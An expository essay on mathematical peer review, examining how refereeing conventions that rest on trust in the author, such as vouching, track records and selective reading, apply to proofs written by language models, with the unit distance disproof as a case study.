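# Refereeing AI-written mathematical proofs: what happens to journal conventions that rest on trust in the author

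## How a mathematics journal decides that a proof is correct

Mathematicians call peer review refereeing. Before a journal publishes a paper, an editor asks an outside expert, the referee, to judge whether its results are correct and worth publishing. The referee mostly reads proofs. A proof derives a statement, step by step, from definitions and from results that others have already established. A long proof usually includes several lemmas, which are smaller statements that the author proves because the main argument needs them.

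A mathematical paper in principle contains everything a referee needs to verify it, whereas a chemistry referee cannot repeat the experiments. In practice, nobody writes down every step of a proof. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, explains that full detail would make most proofs too long for a reader to take in, so authors skip what they consider routine and write "it is easy to see that". Readers differ over what is easy. A gap is a step that the paper does not justify well enough for the reader, whether or not the step is true. Referees find gaps far more often than outright mistakes.

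Two kinds of computer program are now relevant to this process. A language model is trained on a very large body of text and generates new text on request. Given a mathematical problem, it can write text that reads like a proof and is sometimes a valid one. A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks each step of a proof that someone has rewritten in a formal language. Computer checking was not yet routine for published proofs when Greiffenhagen wrote. Ordinarily, one person still reads another person's argument, and checks less of it line by line than outsiders tend to suppose.

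### From submission to decision

Authors often post a paper on arXiv, an online server for papers that no referee has yet read, before they submit it to a journal. An editor looks at the submission and rejects it at once if it is plainly unsuitable. One editor rejected 70 or 80 percent of papers this way, another only 5 percent.

Editors at the leading journals then judge a paper's importance before its correctness. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness*, traces this practice to the early 2000s, when submissions were growing much faster than the supply of experts. The editor asks one or more senior mathematicians for a "quick opinion" on whether the results, assuming the proofs are correct, justify publication in the journal. The expert reads the introduction and skims the rest. One editor expected this to take one to five minutes, while another thought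 half an hour gave an expert a good idea of a paper's significance. The experts reply informally, often naming a journal of the right level for the paper. They may also suggest a younger mathematician, possibly unknown to the editor, who could check the proofs.

At the very top journals, most papers are rejected at this stage, before anybody has checked whether they are correct. For the rest, the editor requests a technical report, usually from a single referee, that deals mainly with correctness. Editors consider this too much work to ask of two people, but they make exceptions for especially noteworthy results and for papers that combine methods from different subfields. Even one referee can be hard to find, since one editor estimates that for some papers perhaps five people in the world can read all the details.

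Mathematics journals typically use single-blind review, in which the referee knows who wrote the paper but the author does not learn who refereed it. In 2022, the American Mathematical Society moved two of its journals to double-blind review, which also hides the author's name from the referee. Editors regard correctness as nearly objective, so some will accept a referee suggested by the author for checking the proof, but not for judging the paper's importance.

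The referee gets a deadline and few other instructions. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, found that editors allowed about 14 weeks on average for a 20-page paper, though many authors think it improper to ask about a paper's progress before six months. Some reports are only a few lines long. A few are longer than the paper itself and consist mostly of detailed comments for the revision. The author then revises the paper, and the referee may read the new version, sometimes more than once.

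The handling editor then decides, or at many top journals makes a recommendation to the editorial board. How much the decision still depends on the proof at this point varies by journal. At some, a good quick opinion amounts to provisional acceptance, and editors put the chance of publication at 80 to 90 percent once a paper reaches a technical referee. At others, the chance stays below half because the technical referee also judges importance. These figures are editors' impressions, as Greiffenhagen could not obtain statistics. Washington University in St. Louis' *Minor revisions* (2026) advises editors to reject a paper when a referee has found a genuine error, explain the problem with mathematical precision, and say which results are sound. According to Geist and colleagues, editors very rarely overrule a referee who recommends rejection.

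### Where this picture comes from

Few people have studied refereeing in mathematics, though mathematicians have long gossiped about it. The fullest evidence comes from Greiffenhagen, who interviewed 87 editors and 8 staff at journal publishers. He asked the editors to describe how their journal handles a manuscript. Afterwards he asked for documents, and collected 120 quick opinions, 100 technical reports and 50 emails.

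The sample is weighted towards senior editors and highly ranked journals. Of the 87 editors, 65 were or had been an editor-in-chief or managing editor, and 70 of the 111 journals they discussed rank in the top quarter of mathematics journals. The interviewees also chose which documents to hand over, since Greiffenhagen had no access to any journal's archive. Both facts probably make refereeing look more careful than it is on average. Several editors thought that checking at lower-ranked journals was thin or almost non-existent, although one argued the reverse, saying that less prominent referees get fewer requests and have more time for each.

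The earlier studies are much smaller. In March 2009 Geist and colleagues sent a five-question survey to 27 editors and received 13 replies. Eleven editors answered the question about proofs. Six wanted the referee to check all of them in detail, five wanted the referee to check some, and nobody chose "none". One of the six added that it would be reasonable to accept a referee checking only some. On average, the editors estimated that about 52 percent of referees do a good job of checking correctness. Thirteen replies are too few to establish a percentage, but the nearly even split on checking proofs suggests that editors disagree about what a referee's job is.

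The same researchers also measured how often referees agree with one another. Journals that use one referee have no second report to compare, so the researchers looked at conferences instead. They used Cohen's kappa, a statistic on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One purely mathematical conference scored 0.78, while the average for two neuroscience journals and two information-science conferences was 0.13. The difference gives some reassurance to editors who rely on a single report, but it rests on one mathematical conference, and two referees can agree on a verdict that is wrong.

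Mejia-Ramos and Weber (2014), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, surveyed 118 mathematicians in leading American departments, mostly about how they read published proofs. The 54 who answered questions about refereeing disagreed about how to do it, including whether to check every detail and whether to trust certain authors. Mejia-Ramos and Weber concluded that refereeing a proof and reading a published one are "substantially different activities". People commonly read published proofs for insight, not to check that they are correct. If so, the referee may be the last reader for some time who sets out to check. Dreher and Heinze (2018) point out as a weakness that only 28 percent of the sample were faculty members and more than half had never refereed for a journal.

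The philosopher Line Edslev Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians. According to Greiffenhagen's summary, she found that referees typically do not check every detail and that they take the author's reputation into account. The editors Greiffenhagen spoke to told him the same.

Apart from the conference figures, all of this evidence rests on what mathematicians report about themselves or their referees, and such reports can mislead. In Mejia-Ramos and Weber's survey, 92 percent agreed that they often skim a proof for its main ideas before reading it line by line. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, later tracked the eye movements of ten mathematicians as each read a research paper they had chosen, and none of them skimmed. The ten were reading to write a summary, not a referee's report, and the people surveyed may have meant something slower by "skimming".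 None of these researchers watched a referee at work. Four separate groups of mathematicians reported that referees do not check everything, so that broad finding seems safe, but claims about exactly how referees divide their time are less secure.

### The standard and the effort

In its 2015 manual for journal editors, which Greiffenhagen quotes, the American Mathematical Society asks only that a referee be "reasonably convinced of the accuracy of the paper". His interviewees used similar language. One explained that a referee would ideally check every line, but in practice often recognises a technique and knows from experience that it will work.

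The technical reports he collected show that referees apply this standard differently. Some certify that everything is correct. Others write that the results "seem correct", and a few admit, "I did not check everything in detail". An editor who receives a sketchy report after months of waiting can ask for a second one, but this delays the paper further. One editor admitted to usually publishing "grudgingly" in this situation. Because the system is anonymous, readers of the journal never find out which kind of refereeing a paper received.

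Referees told Greiffenhagen that a paper takes them roughly eight to ten hours on average. Many recalled far longer jobs. One said that 50 hours was not unusual, and another remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks. Reported times in other disciplines range from two to six hours. The editors Geist and colleagues surveyed expected referees to spend anywhere from 5 to 80 hours on correctness alone, and many declined to give a number because it depends so much on the paper.

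A referee who spends ten hours on a 20-page paper has half an hour for each page. The mathematician Ralph Boas once joked that if his colleague Bochner called a step obvious, you could work it out in half an hour. One such step on each page would take up all of the referee's time. So a referee who spends the usual time on a dense paper has almost certainly taken a good part of it on trust.

Most of Greiffenhagen's editors thought peer review worked reasonably well, but none treated publication as a guarantee that a proof is correct. One said that peer review "adds a bit of certainty". Almost all trusted a published paper more than one that exists only on arXiv, and some journals refuse papers that depend on a result no journal has yet accepted. The mathematician Melvyn Nathanson was more critical, writing that most papers in most refereed journals are not really refereed, because the supposed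 referee glances at the proofs and recommends publication if everything seems all right. He and the editors agree that errors get through, but they differ over how often referees do any serious checking, and there is no good data on this.

The main test of an important result comes after publication, when other mathematicians try to use it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the solution of each of seven famous problems, pays only if at least two years have passed since publication and the solution has won general acceptance among mathematicians. A journal's judgement is therefore provisional, though it may be the only one a paper receives if nobody goes on to use it.

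### Four supports, and three kinds of AI-written proof

Half an hour a page can be enough because refereeing rests on four things that emerge from Greiffenhagen's interviews, though he does not group them this way. The author vouches for the proof after checking it, and his or her reputation suffers if it is wrong. The author usually has a track record, so colleagues know something about how often his or her earlier proofs in the area were right. The referee reads selectively, working closely through the key steps, where the difficulty should lie, and anything that looks suspicious, while accepting plausible passages unchecked. The author answers questions when the referee gets stuck.

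These supports depend on one another. It is sensible for a referee to skip a plausible page if a competent person with something to lose has already worked through it, and much less sensible otherwise. Likewise, an author's reply to a question is informative partly because the author has already thought about that step.

All of this evidence concerns human authors. A proof is AI-written if a language model produced most of its argument, whoever submits it. The submitter, a person or company, may be able to supply everything an ordinary author would, or hardly any of it, depending largely on what they have done with the proof since the model produced it. There are three cases to distinguish.

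Someone may submit an AI-written proof that nobody has understood. The submitter may have decent reasons for believing it, such as the model's earlier successes, but cannot explain why a given step holds. If a referee asks about a step, the submitter can only put the question to the model and forward its answer.

In another case, a mathematician has read the whole proof, become convinced of it, and adopted it as his or her own. That person can vouch for the proof and answer questions about it, but may not know the subject as well as someone who found the argument. Someone who has spent a year failing to prove a theorem has learned which approaches break down and where, which a finished proof may not show.

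In the remaining case, a person and a model write the paper together, trading ideas, lemmas and drafts. The person may understand some parts thoroughly and have accepted others because they looked right. Human co-authors divide their work in a similar way, but normally someone can answer for each part.

The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. A proof that nobody has understood moves into the second case as soon as someone competent reads it properly and takes responsibility for it, and a jointly written paper may contain a single lemma that belongs in the first. The text of a paper doesn't show which case it falls under, so an editor who wants to know has to ask the submitter.

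## What the author's name tells the referee

Most mathematics referees know who wrote the paper they are reading, and from the name they learn who vouches for the proof and what track record that person has. Philosophers discuss this kind of reliance, believing something because somebody else says so, under the heading of testimony.

### Relying on evidence that someone else holds

People hold most of their beliefs without having seen the evidence. In *Epistemic dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists some of his own, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for some of these himself but, as Almassi (2007) summarises the point in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, the world is too large and his time and intellect too limited for him to do so in general. His belief about the carburettor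 can still be reasonable if a mechanic has looked at the car and he has some reason to trust the mechanic. Both conditions matter, because the usual reliability of mechanics doesn't help him if none has looked at the car.

Mathematics is only partly an exception, since a proof puts the evidence on the page but not every mathematician checks it. Geist and colleagues know mathematicians who re-prove even classical results before using them. They also mention an American set theorist who teaches graduate students to read a theorem, cover its proof and try to prove it themselves. Many other mathematicians use published theorems as black boxes, sometimes because they have little choice. Thomas Hales wrote of one fundamental theorem whose proof ran to 1,728 pages in preprint. He wondered whether the reputations of the author and editors were enough to cite it, and said he would count himself very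 fortunate to work through the proof in a year.

A referee also depends on the author at each step the author leaves out. Geist and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Don Fallis between steps the author has checked in full but omits to save space, and "untraversed gaps", which the author has never directly verified. A reader often cannot tell from the page which kind an omitted step is. When a careful author writes "it is easy to see", the referee assumes that the author has seen it. The referee cannot assume this of an AI-written proof that nobody has understood, because no person has seen why the step holds.

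Philosophers disagree about how much support testimony needs. Followers of Thomas Reid treat it as a basic source of knowledge, like memory, and think we may accept what people tell us unless something counts against it. Followers of David Hume want positive reasons for believing the speaker. The dispute hardly matters for a paper by a known colleague, because the referee has some grounds for trust and no special grounds for doubt. It matters more when the submitter does not understand the proof. Believing people makes sense when they know what they are talking about, and this submitter doesn't know whether the proof is right. The referee then needs positive evidence about the model's reliability or the proof itself.

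### Who answers for a mistake

All the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed held the author primarily responsible for correctness. One reasoned that the author knows the paper's substance better than anybody else "by several orders of magnitude". Another assigned 100 percent of the responsibility to the author and 85 percent to the referee, because he wanted the numbers to add up to more than 100. This arrangement is older than modern peer review. Greiffenhagen cites the historian Burnham's view that the greatest change in nineteenth-century scientific publishing was that journals largely stopped printing anonymous contributions, so that a named person answered for each claim.

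Referees rely on this division of labour. Geist and colleagues reproduce an interview in which a mathematician described being asked to referee a 50-page paper by someone famous when he was short of time. The argument seemed plausible, but he wasn't sure of it, and he couldn't tell whether the problem was in the paper or in his own knowledge. He said that in that position you tend to believe the paper, because the author is the one publishing it.

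Authors are not supposed to rely on referees to find their errors. A few of Greiffenhagen's editors complained about younger mathematicians who treat refereeing as what Paul Halmos called "an error-catching service". One had heard junior colleagues say they would wait for a journal to accept their result before using it in further work. The editor responded, "If you're not willing to vouch for it, who else can?"

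The complaint has a practical basis. If the author relies on the referee to check the passages that the referee takes on trust, nobody may have checked them. Someone who forwards an AI-written proof that nobody has understood puts the referee in a worse position than the nervous junior colleague does, because the junior colleague has at least worked through the argument and can probably name a particular worry.

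### When it is worth submitting

Vouching also affects which proofs reach a journal. Suppose an author gains b if a submitted proof turns out to be right and loses c if it turns out to be wrong. If the author's confidence in the proof is q, the expected value of submitting it is qb − (1 − q)c, which is positive only when q is greater than c/(b + c).

The numbers from here on are illustrative, as nobody has measured these gains and losses. Set b = 1. An author who would lose nine times as much from an error as they would gain from a success (c = 9) should submit only when more than 90 percent confident. If they would lose only half as much as they would gain (c = 0.5), the threshold falls to 33 percent.

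The confidence authors require before submitting can greatly affect how many of the papers a referee receives are correct. Suppose authors judge their drafts accurately, and their confidence in them is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Authors who submit only when their confidence is above 0.9 will be right about 95 percent of the time, compared with about 67 percent for those who submit above 0.33. In the first case, the referee can expect a paper to be correct before reading it.

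Real authors do not always behave this way. Some are overconfident, and some may submit a proof they are less sure of because a job application makes a publication worth more to them than usual. But the basic pattern agrees with Riehl's observations as a mathematician and journal editor in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* She asks why mathematics has largely avoided the replication crisis, in which other sciences found that many published results did not hold up when researchers repeated the work. Part of her answer is that human mathematicians are careful about claiming to have a proof.

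A submitter who cannot judge the proof has no such confidence to act on. The best available substitute is the model's general success rate on similar problems, which is the same for every proof in the batch. Suppose that rate is 60 percent. If the submitter's threshold is 33 percent, he or she sends the journal every proof, including the 40 in every hundred that are wrong. If the threshold is 90 percent, he or she sends none, and the journal loses the 60 in every hundred that are correct. Raising the penalty for errors can stop such a submitter from submitting but cannot teach him or her to tell good proofs from bad ones, though it might persuade the submitter to find someone who can.

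The submitter could also ask the model how sure it is, or have a second model look for errors. Either might help sort the batch, but the submitter needs to know how often those assessments are right, and so does a referee asked to rely on them.

### Track records and how closely referees read

How closely referees check a paper depends on its author. One editor who answered Geist and colleagues' survey wrote that almost nothing needs checking when the author is well known, because submitting a correct paper is that author's concern, but insisted on a full check of good results from somebody less known. Another editor told Greiffenhagen, "New authors are young, you don't trust them yet", and a third, also speaking to Greiffenhagen, thought that refereeing would break down if every paper got the scrutiny given to a new PhD's.

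This trust has limits. Referees told Greiffenhagen that an author who is strong in one part of a subject may be much weaker in another, and that they check more carefully when such an author works outside their area. He also found that people giving quick opinions may warn the editor that an author has had "correctness issues in the past". In one case the warning was about a possible referee, whose own papers often lacked detail. A useful track record is therefore specific to an area and includes failures.

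Many mathematicians feel strongly about knowing the author's name. When the American Mathematical Society tried double-blind refereeing in the 1970s, opponents objected passionately, and some argued that papers would become impossible to referee. The society tried again in 2022 on the grounds that hiding names reduces implicit bias. A referee can infer something about an author's past accuracy from the name, but may also make assumptions based on the author's university, nationality or gender. Careful authors from obscure places get less benefit of the doubt than their work deserves, so relying less on names would have advantages as well as drawbacks.

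Trust in an author can also mislead. The Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky learned this from his own work, as he described in a 2014 essay for the Institute for Advanced Study. In 1992–93 he wrote a paper that became part of the foundation for motivic cohomology, a theory in algebraic geometry. His approach, developed with Andrei Suslin and Eric Friedlander, avoided a lemma by Spencer Bloch because Suslin had found a mistake in Bloch's proof.

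From 1993 several groups studied Voevodsky's paper in seminars and used it in their research. None noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong too. Voevodsky discovered the error in 1999–2000, while giving lectures at which Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. The lemma could not be saved as stated, but Voevodsky proved a weaker and more complicated version that was enough for all the applications. He published the corrected argument in 2006.

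His explanation was that a technical argument "by a trusted author" is "hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and resembles arguments that people know to be correct. The seminar groups were not careless in accepting the lemma, since they had a good reason to believe it and little reason to spend a week checking it.

In a second episode, somebody did object. Carlos Simpson posted a paper in 1998 claiming a counterexample to a result that Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov had published in 1989. Simpson could not say where their proof went wrong, so either side might have been mistaken. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it did not apply. Other researchers stopped using the result, but nobody confronted two people with such strong reputations. Voevodsky still believed the result until the autumn of 2013.

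We can't estimate how often trust misleads referees from two errors by one mathematician, and we know about these two because they came to light. But they do show that a strong reputation can keep an error from being noticed for years. The 1993 case is also encouraging, because the author was still lecturing on his proof years later, found the mistake himself and cared enough to repair it. If nobody has understood a proof, there may be no one to find and repair its mistakes in this way.

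An author's stated doubts can show a referee where to start checking. Riehl gives the example of Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, who said publicly that he had doubts about one of his own proofs. He added that, as far as he knew, every study group working through the theory had stopped before reaching it. Language models write more evenly. Riehl says that a lot of the mathematical text leading models produce is pretty good and "all of it looks good". An AI-written proof can therefore resemble arguments known to be correct, as in Voevodsky's warning, but have no trusted author.

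### What a weaker filter does to the journal

A short calculation shows how much the quality of submissions matters. Suppose a share p of the submitted papers is right. Referees catch a share d of the wrong ones, and they never reject a right one. The probability that an accepted paper is right is then

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

Suppose 95 of 100 submissions are right (p = 0.95) and referees catch half of the wrong papers (d = 0.5). The journal then accepts the 95 right papers and, on average, 2.5 wrong ones, so an accepted paper is right with probability 0.974. If only 60 of the 100 are right, the same referees miss 20 of the 40 wrong papers, and the probability that an accepted paper is right falls to 0.75.

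One accepted paper in 39 is wrong in the first case and one in four in the second, even though the referees are equally good at spotting errors. To get back to 0.974, referees in the second case would have to catch 96 percent of errors instead of 50 percent, letting through only about 1.6 of the 40 wrong papers. These values of p and d are again illustrative, and 0.6 in particular is not an estimate for any AI system.

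The same formula helps explain why referees read famous authors' papers lightly. An author whose submissions are right 97.5 percent of the time would meet the 0.974 standard even if nobody refereed the papers. For an author who is right 90 percent of the time, referees would have to catch about 76 percent of the errors. So the editor who thought that almost nothing needs checking in a well-known author's paper may have been allocating scarce time sensibly. It would be a mistake to read a submission that lightly when nobody knows its p.

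The calculation is pessimistic about d, because referees who know that many of the papers are wrong will probably read more suspiciously. How much this raises d depends on how much time they have and how easy errors in AI-written proofs are to see. The calculation also leaves out correct papers that a journal rejects because it cannot find anyone to check them properly. A journal could keep its accepted papers very reliable by rejecting everything doubtful, but it would then turn away authors whose correct proofs looked doubtful.

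### Can a model have a track record?

In some ways it should be easier to establish a model's track record than a person's. Researchers can give one version of a model hundreds of problems and have experts grade every answer, a test no mathematician would agree to take. Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reports on an early attempt at this kind of testing, First Proof, in which 30 mathematicians met at Harvard in June 2026 to grade the work of four AI systems on ten problems.

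Ten problems are a small sample, though. If a model has the same probability of being right each time, independently, ten correct proofs out of ten are still compatible, at the usual 5 percent significance level, with a true success rate of only 74 percent. Ruling out a rate of 95 percent or lower would take 59 correct proofs in a row. The proofs would also have to come from the area in question, since success in combinatorics may be little evidence of reliability in algebraic geometry.

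By that standard few human authors have a track record either, as not many people write 59 papers in one narrow area. Colleagues trust an author partly because they know who trained that person and have seen how he or she answers questions in seminars and reacts to mistakes. People also change slowly, so a paper from five years ago is still evidence about the person who wrote it. A company may replace a model within months, and change the instructions or software around it even more often. The new version might well be better on average, but a referee can't tell from that whether it has become worse at some particular kind of argument.

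Most of what outsiders see of a model's record is also selective. Johnson describes mathematicians who find that companies publicize the tools' successes, but that the tools perform unevenly when the mathematicians try them. One of them, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, said that it takes a lot of effort to convince yourself that a model's answer is right, and that a model "doesn't write in an honest way". He may have meant that the text doesn't indicate where the difficulty lies.

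Human authors also rarely publish their failed attempts. But when a theorem they claimed turns out to be wrong, colleagues remember who claimed it. The equivalent for a model would be a list, organized by area of mathematics, of every proof that one fixed version had claimed, including the wrong ones. Referees could use such a list if the company published it. A list of successes from several versions, some of which nobody outside the company can run, is much less useful to them.

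### Who else could vouch

A submitter who cannot vouch for a proof might rely on the reputation of someone who can. Journals could require a human to sign every paper, for example, and many authorship rules already tend toward this requirement. But if the signer hasn't read the proof, the signature shows the referee only that they were willing to take the risk.

Suppose, as in the earlier numbers, that a model is right 60 percent of the time, and count a success as 1. If an error hurts the signer half as much as a success helps, each unread submission has a positive expected value of 0.4. If an error hurts nine times as much as a success helps, the expected value is −3, and a sensible person refuses to sign. Signatures therefore do some good if errors hurt the people who sign, but they may not hurt much. A newcomer has little mathematical reputation to lose, and an established mathematician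 may hope that colleagues will blame the model.

Companies have plenty of reputation to lose but also more to gain, and the threshold c/(b + c) depends on the ratio between the two. If an AI company would lose ten times as much as a professor from a false announcement and gain ten times as much from a true one, it should be as cautious as the professor. A company that announces hundreds of proofs may be less cautious, because one error among them attracts less notice than an error in a single famous paper. But a company can also pay for checking before it announces anything. If mathematicians on its staff have read the proof closely, the referee should rely on their judgement, and it would help to know their names.

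The most persuasive example of vouching for a model's work comes from outside experts. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős, and that external mathematicians had checked the proof. The problem, from 1946, is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that the largest possible number is at most n to a power that approaches 1 as n increases. The model constructed sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for some fixed ε above zero and arbitrarily large n. In the version that the outside mathematicians wrote up, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive number refutes the conjecture.

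The companion paper *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues, gives a complete proof in a few pages, followed by individual comments. The comments show quite different kinds of checking. Two people at OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the model's solution because he knew the relevant number theory, and he writes that he was soon convinced it was correct. Thomas Bloom calls the original AI proof "completely valid". Will Sawin read it and found a simplification, which is hard to do without understanding the argument. Arul Shankar praises the AI proof as a clean execution of a beautiful idea, and Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried to find a counterexample, would accept it for any journal without hesitation.

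Timothy Gowers says that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail. He would still have recommended acceptance if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics* and the editors had asked him for a quick opinion. The two positions are consistent because a quick opinion takes the proof's correctness for granted. But a reader who saw only a list of nine eminent names might suppose that all nine had done what Litt did. Noga Alon, Victor Wang and Melanie Matchett Wood admire the argument in their individual remarks without saying which parts they checked themselves.

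The group also wrote its own proof, which Alon and colleagues describe as a human-digested version of the AI argument, somewhat simplified and somewhat more general. For instance, the model had used several prime numbers where one is enough. People at OpenAI had also improved the presentation of the file that the group calls the AI proof, with the help of Codex, another of the company's tools. By signing a proof in their own words, the nine authors vouch for it in the ordinary way, and readers no longer need to trust the model or OpenAI. The group's assurance about the original file comes mainly from individual statements by Litt and Bloom.

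*The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) notes that, before relying on a proof, many mathematicians want several experts to say they have checked it. It argues that this is reasonable because people with different backgrounds check in different ways, so each additional expert makes a remaining error less likely. In the illustrative calculation above, five referees who each independently catch half of the errors would together catch about 97 percent, which would be enough to make up for the fall in p from 0.95 to 0.6.

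Independent checks are hard to get, however. Experts who read the same file and discuss it may overlook the same thing. In the unit distance case, OpenAI helped choose the readers, and according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, it solicited the companion paper. That is some reason for caution, but not a strong one, because choosing the readers did not let OpenAI decide their conclusions, and each reader had a reputation to lose. Any number theorist can also check the written-out proof independently.

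It would be much harder to give an ordinary paper the same treatment, which brought an impressive amount of expertise to one proof. Wood thinks a group with this much expertise would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one a month earlier and spent as long on it as they spent on the model's solution. She also warns that a single success doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. She expects that it will often be easier for a model to produce something that convinces people than to produce a correct argument.

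Wang attributes the smooth verification partly to the proof's length. It takes only a few pages for a reader with a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory. He suspects the participants might have been less willing to spend time on the details if it had been a bit longer. The problem was also one of the best known in its field. The editor of a specialist journal who receives a 60-page AI-written proof of a technical lemma will usually be looking for one referee, and is unlikely to find one who reads all of it.

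## Reading the key steps and accepting the rest

When Greiffenhagen asked his interviewees how they check a paper, many began by saying that they would not go through it line by line. One warned that if you do, "you won't see the woods for the trees".

The referee first works out what the author proves, in what order and by which techniques. Some steps then look doable because the referee recognises a technique that ought to work and could carry it out if necessary. The referee spends most of the time on the steps they have no idea how to do.

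Referees rely heavily on prior knowledge to find these key steps. Someone who has tried to solve a well-known problem remembers where the attempts failed. One interviewee said he would open a 70-page paper on such a problem at page 37, "because I know that this is where the action has to be".

The rest of the paper gets much less attention. Another interviewee had recently refereed a 34-page paper. He read the first part very carefully, thought it excellent, and "simply believed the second part" because it was plausible. A third thought that older mathematicians are especially likely to skip the author's proof of a lemma if they can see how to prove it themselves.

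Some warning signs make a referee go back to a passage they would otherwise have accepted. One is a result that seems too strong for the method. Suppose an author claims that every prime above 2 has some property, but the argument uses only the fact that these primes are odd. The same argument would apply to 9 and 15. If 9 doesn't have the property, the referee knows the proof is wrong before finding the bad step.

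Another sign is a clash with known results. An interviewee said he often finds mistakes by noticing a small lemma that doesn't quite fit what other papers in the area have led him to expect. He can't say at first what is wrong with it, but he usually finds the problem once he looks. Referees also notice when the writing becomes careless or the level of detail suddenly changes. One said he would then want "every word to be checked".

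A result that is too strong or contradicts other results is suspicious no matter who wrote the paper. But a change in the level of detail is informative only if the writer tends to become vague or careless where the argument is weak.

### How much readers accept on sight

Greiffenhagen's interviewees described their own habits, and a few experiments partly check such descriptions. Weber's *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (2008) reports on eight mathematicians, none of them specialists in number theory, who thought aloud while they judged short arguments in that field. Weber told them that students had written four of the arguments, and that a mathematician might submit the other four to an expository journal. Only two of the mathematicians had time to look at every argument.

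Between them, the eight readers met 225 assertions that they could reasonably have questioned. They accepted 122 at once without comment, rejected 20, and were undecided about six. They were unsure about the other 77 at first, then found some reason to accept them. In 48 of these cases they reasoned from properties of the numbers, although only 15 of the explanations came close to being proofs. In 19 cases they relied on examples. One reader accepted, correctly but without proof, that 3^a + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even, after checking only a = 2.

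So these readers accepted more than half of the assertions on sight, even though the arguments were only a few lines long and a researcher was watching. Many of the assertions were easy, so the readers weren't necessarily careless, but the result suggests that mathematicians read for plausibility much of the time, as Greiffenhagen's interviewees said.

Weber's participants also described how their reading changes outside their own field. One worked in analysis, where he knew many examples and counterexamples and had a good sense of whether an argument would work. In number theory he didn't trust his intuition and felt he had to check every step. Another said that if he got stuck on a published proof in an unfamiliar field, he would probably just believe it. Selective reading therefore needs a specialist, because other readers may not know which steps to check.

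The apparent author matters too. Four of the eight said they would be more inclined to assume a strange step was wrong if a student had written it, but would work harder to see what a colleague meant. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* describes a more direct test, in which nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments. Their evaluations of identical arguments changed when the researchers changed the supposed author. An AI-written proof may read like a colleague's work, so a referee may give it the same benefit of the doubt, whatever the model's error rate.

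### Do referees really get the outline first?

Researchers have argued most about the first stage of selective reading. Seven of Weber's eight participants worked out the structure of an argument, such as whether it was a proof by contradiction, before checking its lines. Several also told him they would normally glance through the whole proof first. Inglis and Alcock tested this in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012) by recording the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they each judged six short proofs.

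A reader who skims a proof first should reach its last line early. On average, the mathematicians first looked at the last line after half of their reading time had passed, and the students after 66 percent. However, the mathematicians moved their eyes back and forth between neighbouring lines more than the students did. Alcock (Oxford University Press, 2016) adds that they did this particularly when the text did not state the reason for a step. They were probably working out why one line followed from another.

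Weber and Mejia-Ramos objected in 2013 that averages hide differences between individual readings. By their analysis, half of the mathematicians had finished a first pass through one of the proofs within 30 percent of their reading time. Inglis and Alcock replied in *Skimming* that a single early glance at the last line proves very little. One reader's eyes touched the last line after 0.6 percent of the time and did not return to it until 51 percent, and Inglis and Alcock attributed the first glance to a blink or head movement. In the full records, they found that the fastest first pass took about 30 percent of the reading time, and both sides thought it would be strange to call that skimming.

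The proofs were also very short, so Inglis and Alcock used research papers of 4 to 53 pages in their later study, which found no skimming. They counted a reading as a skim if the reader's attention reached the last third of the paper in the first third of the reading time. Five of the ten readers read more or less straight through, and three went back to reread particular sections.

That left a doubt about whether people referee a paper the way they read it for a summary. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) compared the two purposes in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* and found negligible differences in how people read. This reduces the doubt, but a referee also reads for longer. The ten readings lasted between 17 and 65 minutes. If such a reading is what mathematicians call a skim, a referee who spends ten hours on a paper could easily use the first hour to get the outline.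 None of these experiments followed a reader through several days of checking.

Readers can treat a proof as a set of blocks whether or not they skim it. In an exploratory 2011 study, *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejia-Ramos interviewed nine mathematicians and identified three ways of reading a published proof: relying on the authority of others who have read it, going line by line, and reading it in modules. A referee usually has no earlier readers to rely on except the author.

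### Would another referee agree?

Two experts may read the same step closely and still disagree about it. In the 2012 experiment, the mathematicians reliably rejected the three proofs with clear mistakes but split six to six over an argument from calculus. One thought it was probably valid but worried about the assumptions "hidden under the hood". Another didn't know which definitions of the exponential and the logarithm the author was using.

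Weber's participants had similar trouble with a five-line argument that a number n is divisible by 3 if n² is. The argument goes straight from n·n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n. All eight noticed that this step follows from the standard theorem that a prime dividing a product must divide one of the factors. Five still judged the proof invalid, two judged it valid, and one would not decide. They agreed about the mathematics but didn't know whether the student was allowed to use that theorem without proving it.

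Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 mathematicians to evaluate a single argument from undergraduate calculus and again found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who accepted it were less confident than those who rejected it, but they usually kept their verdict after hearing an objection other mathematicians had raised.

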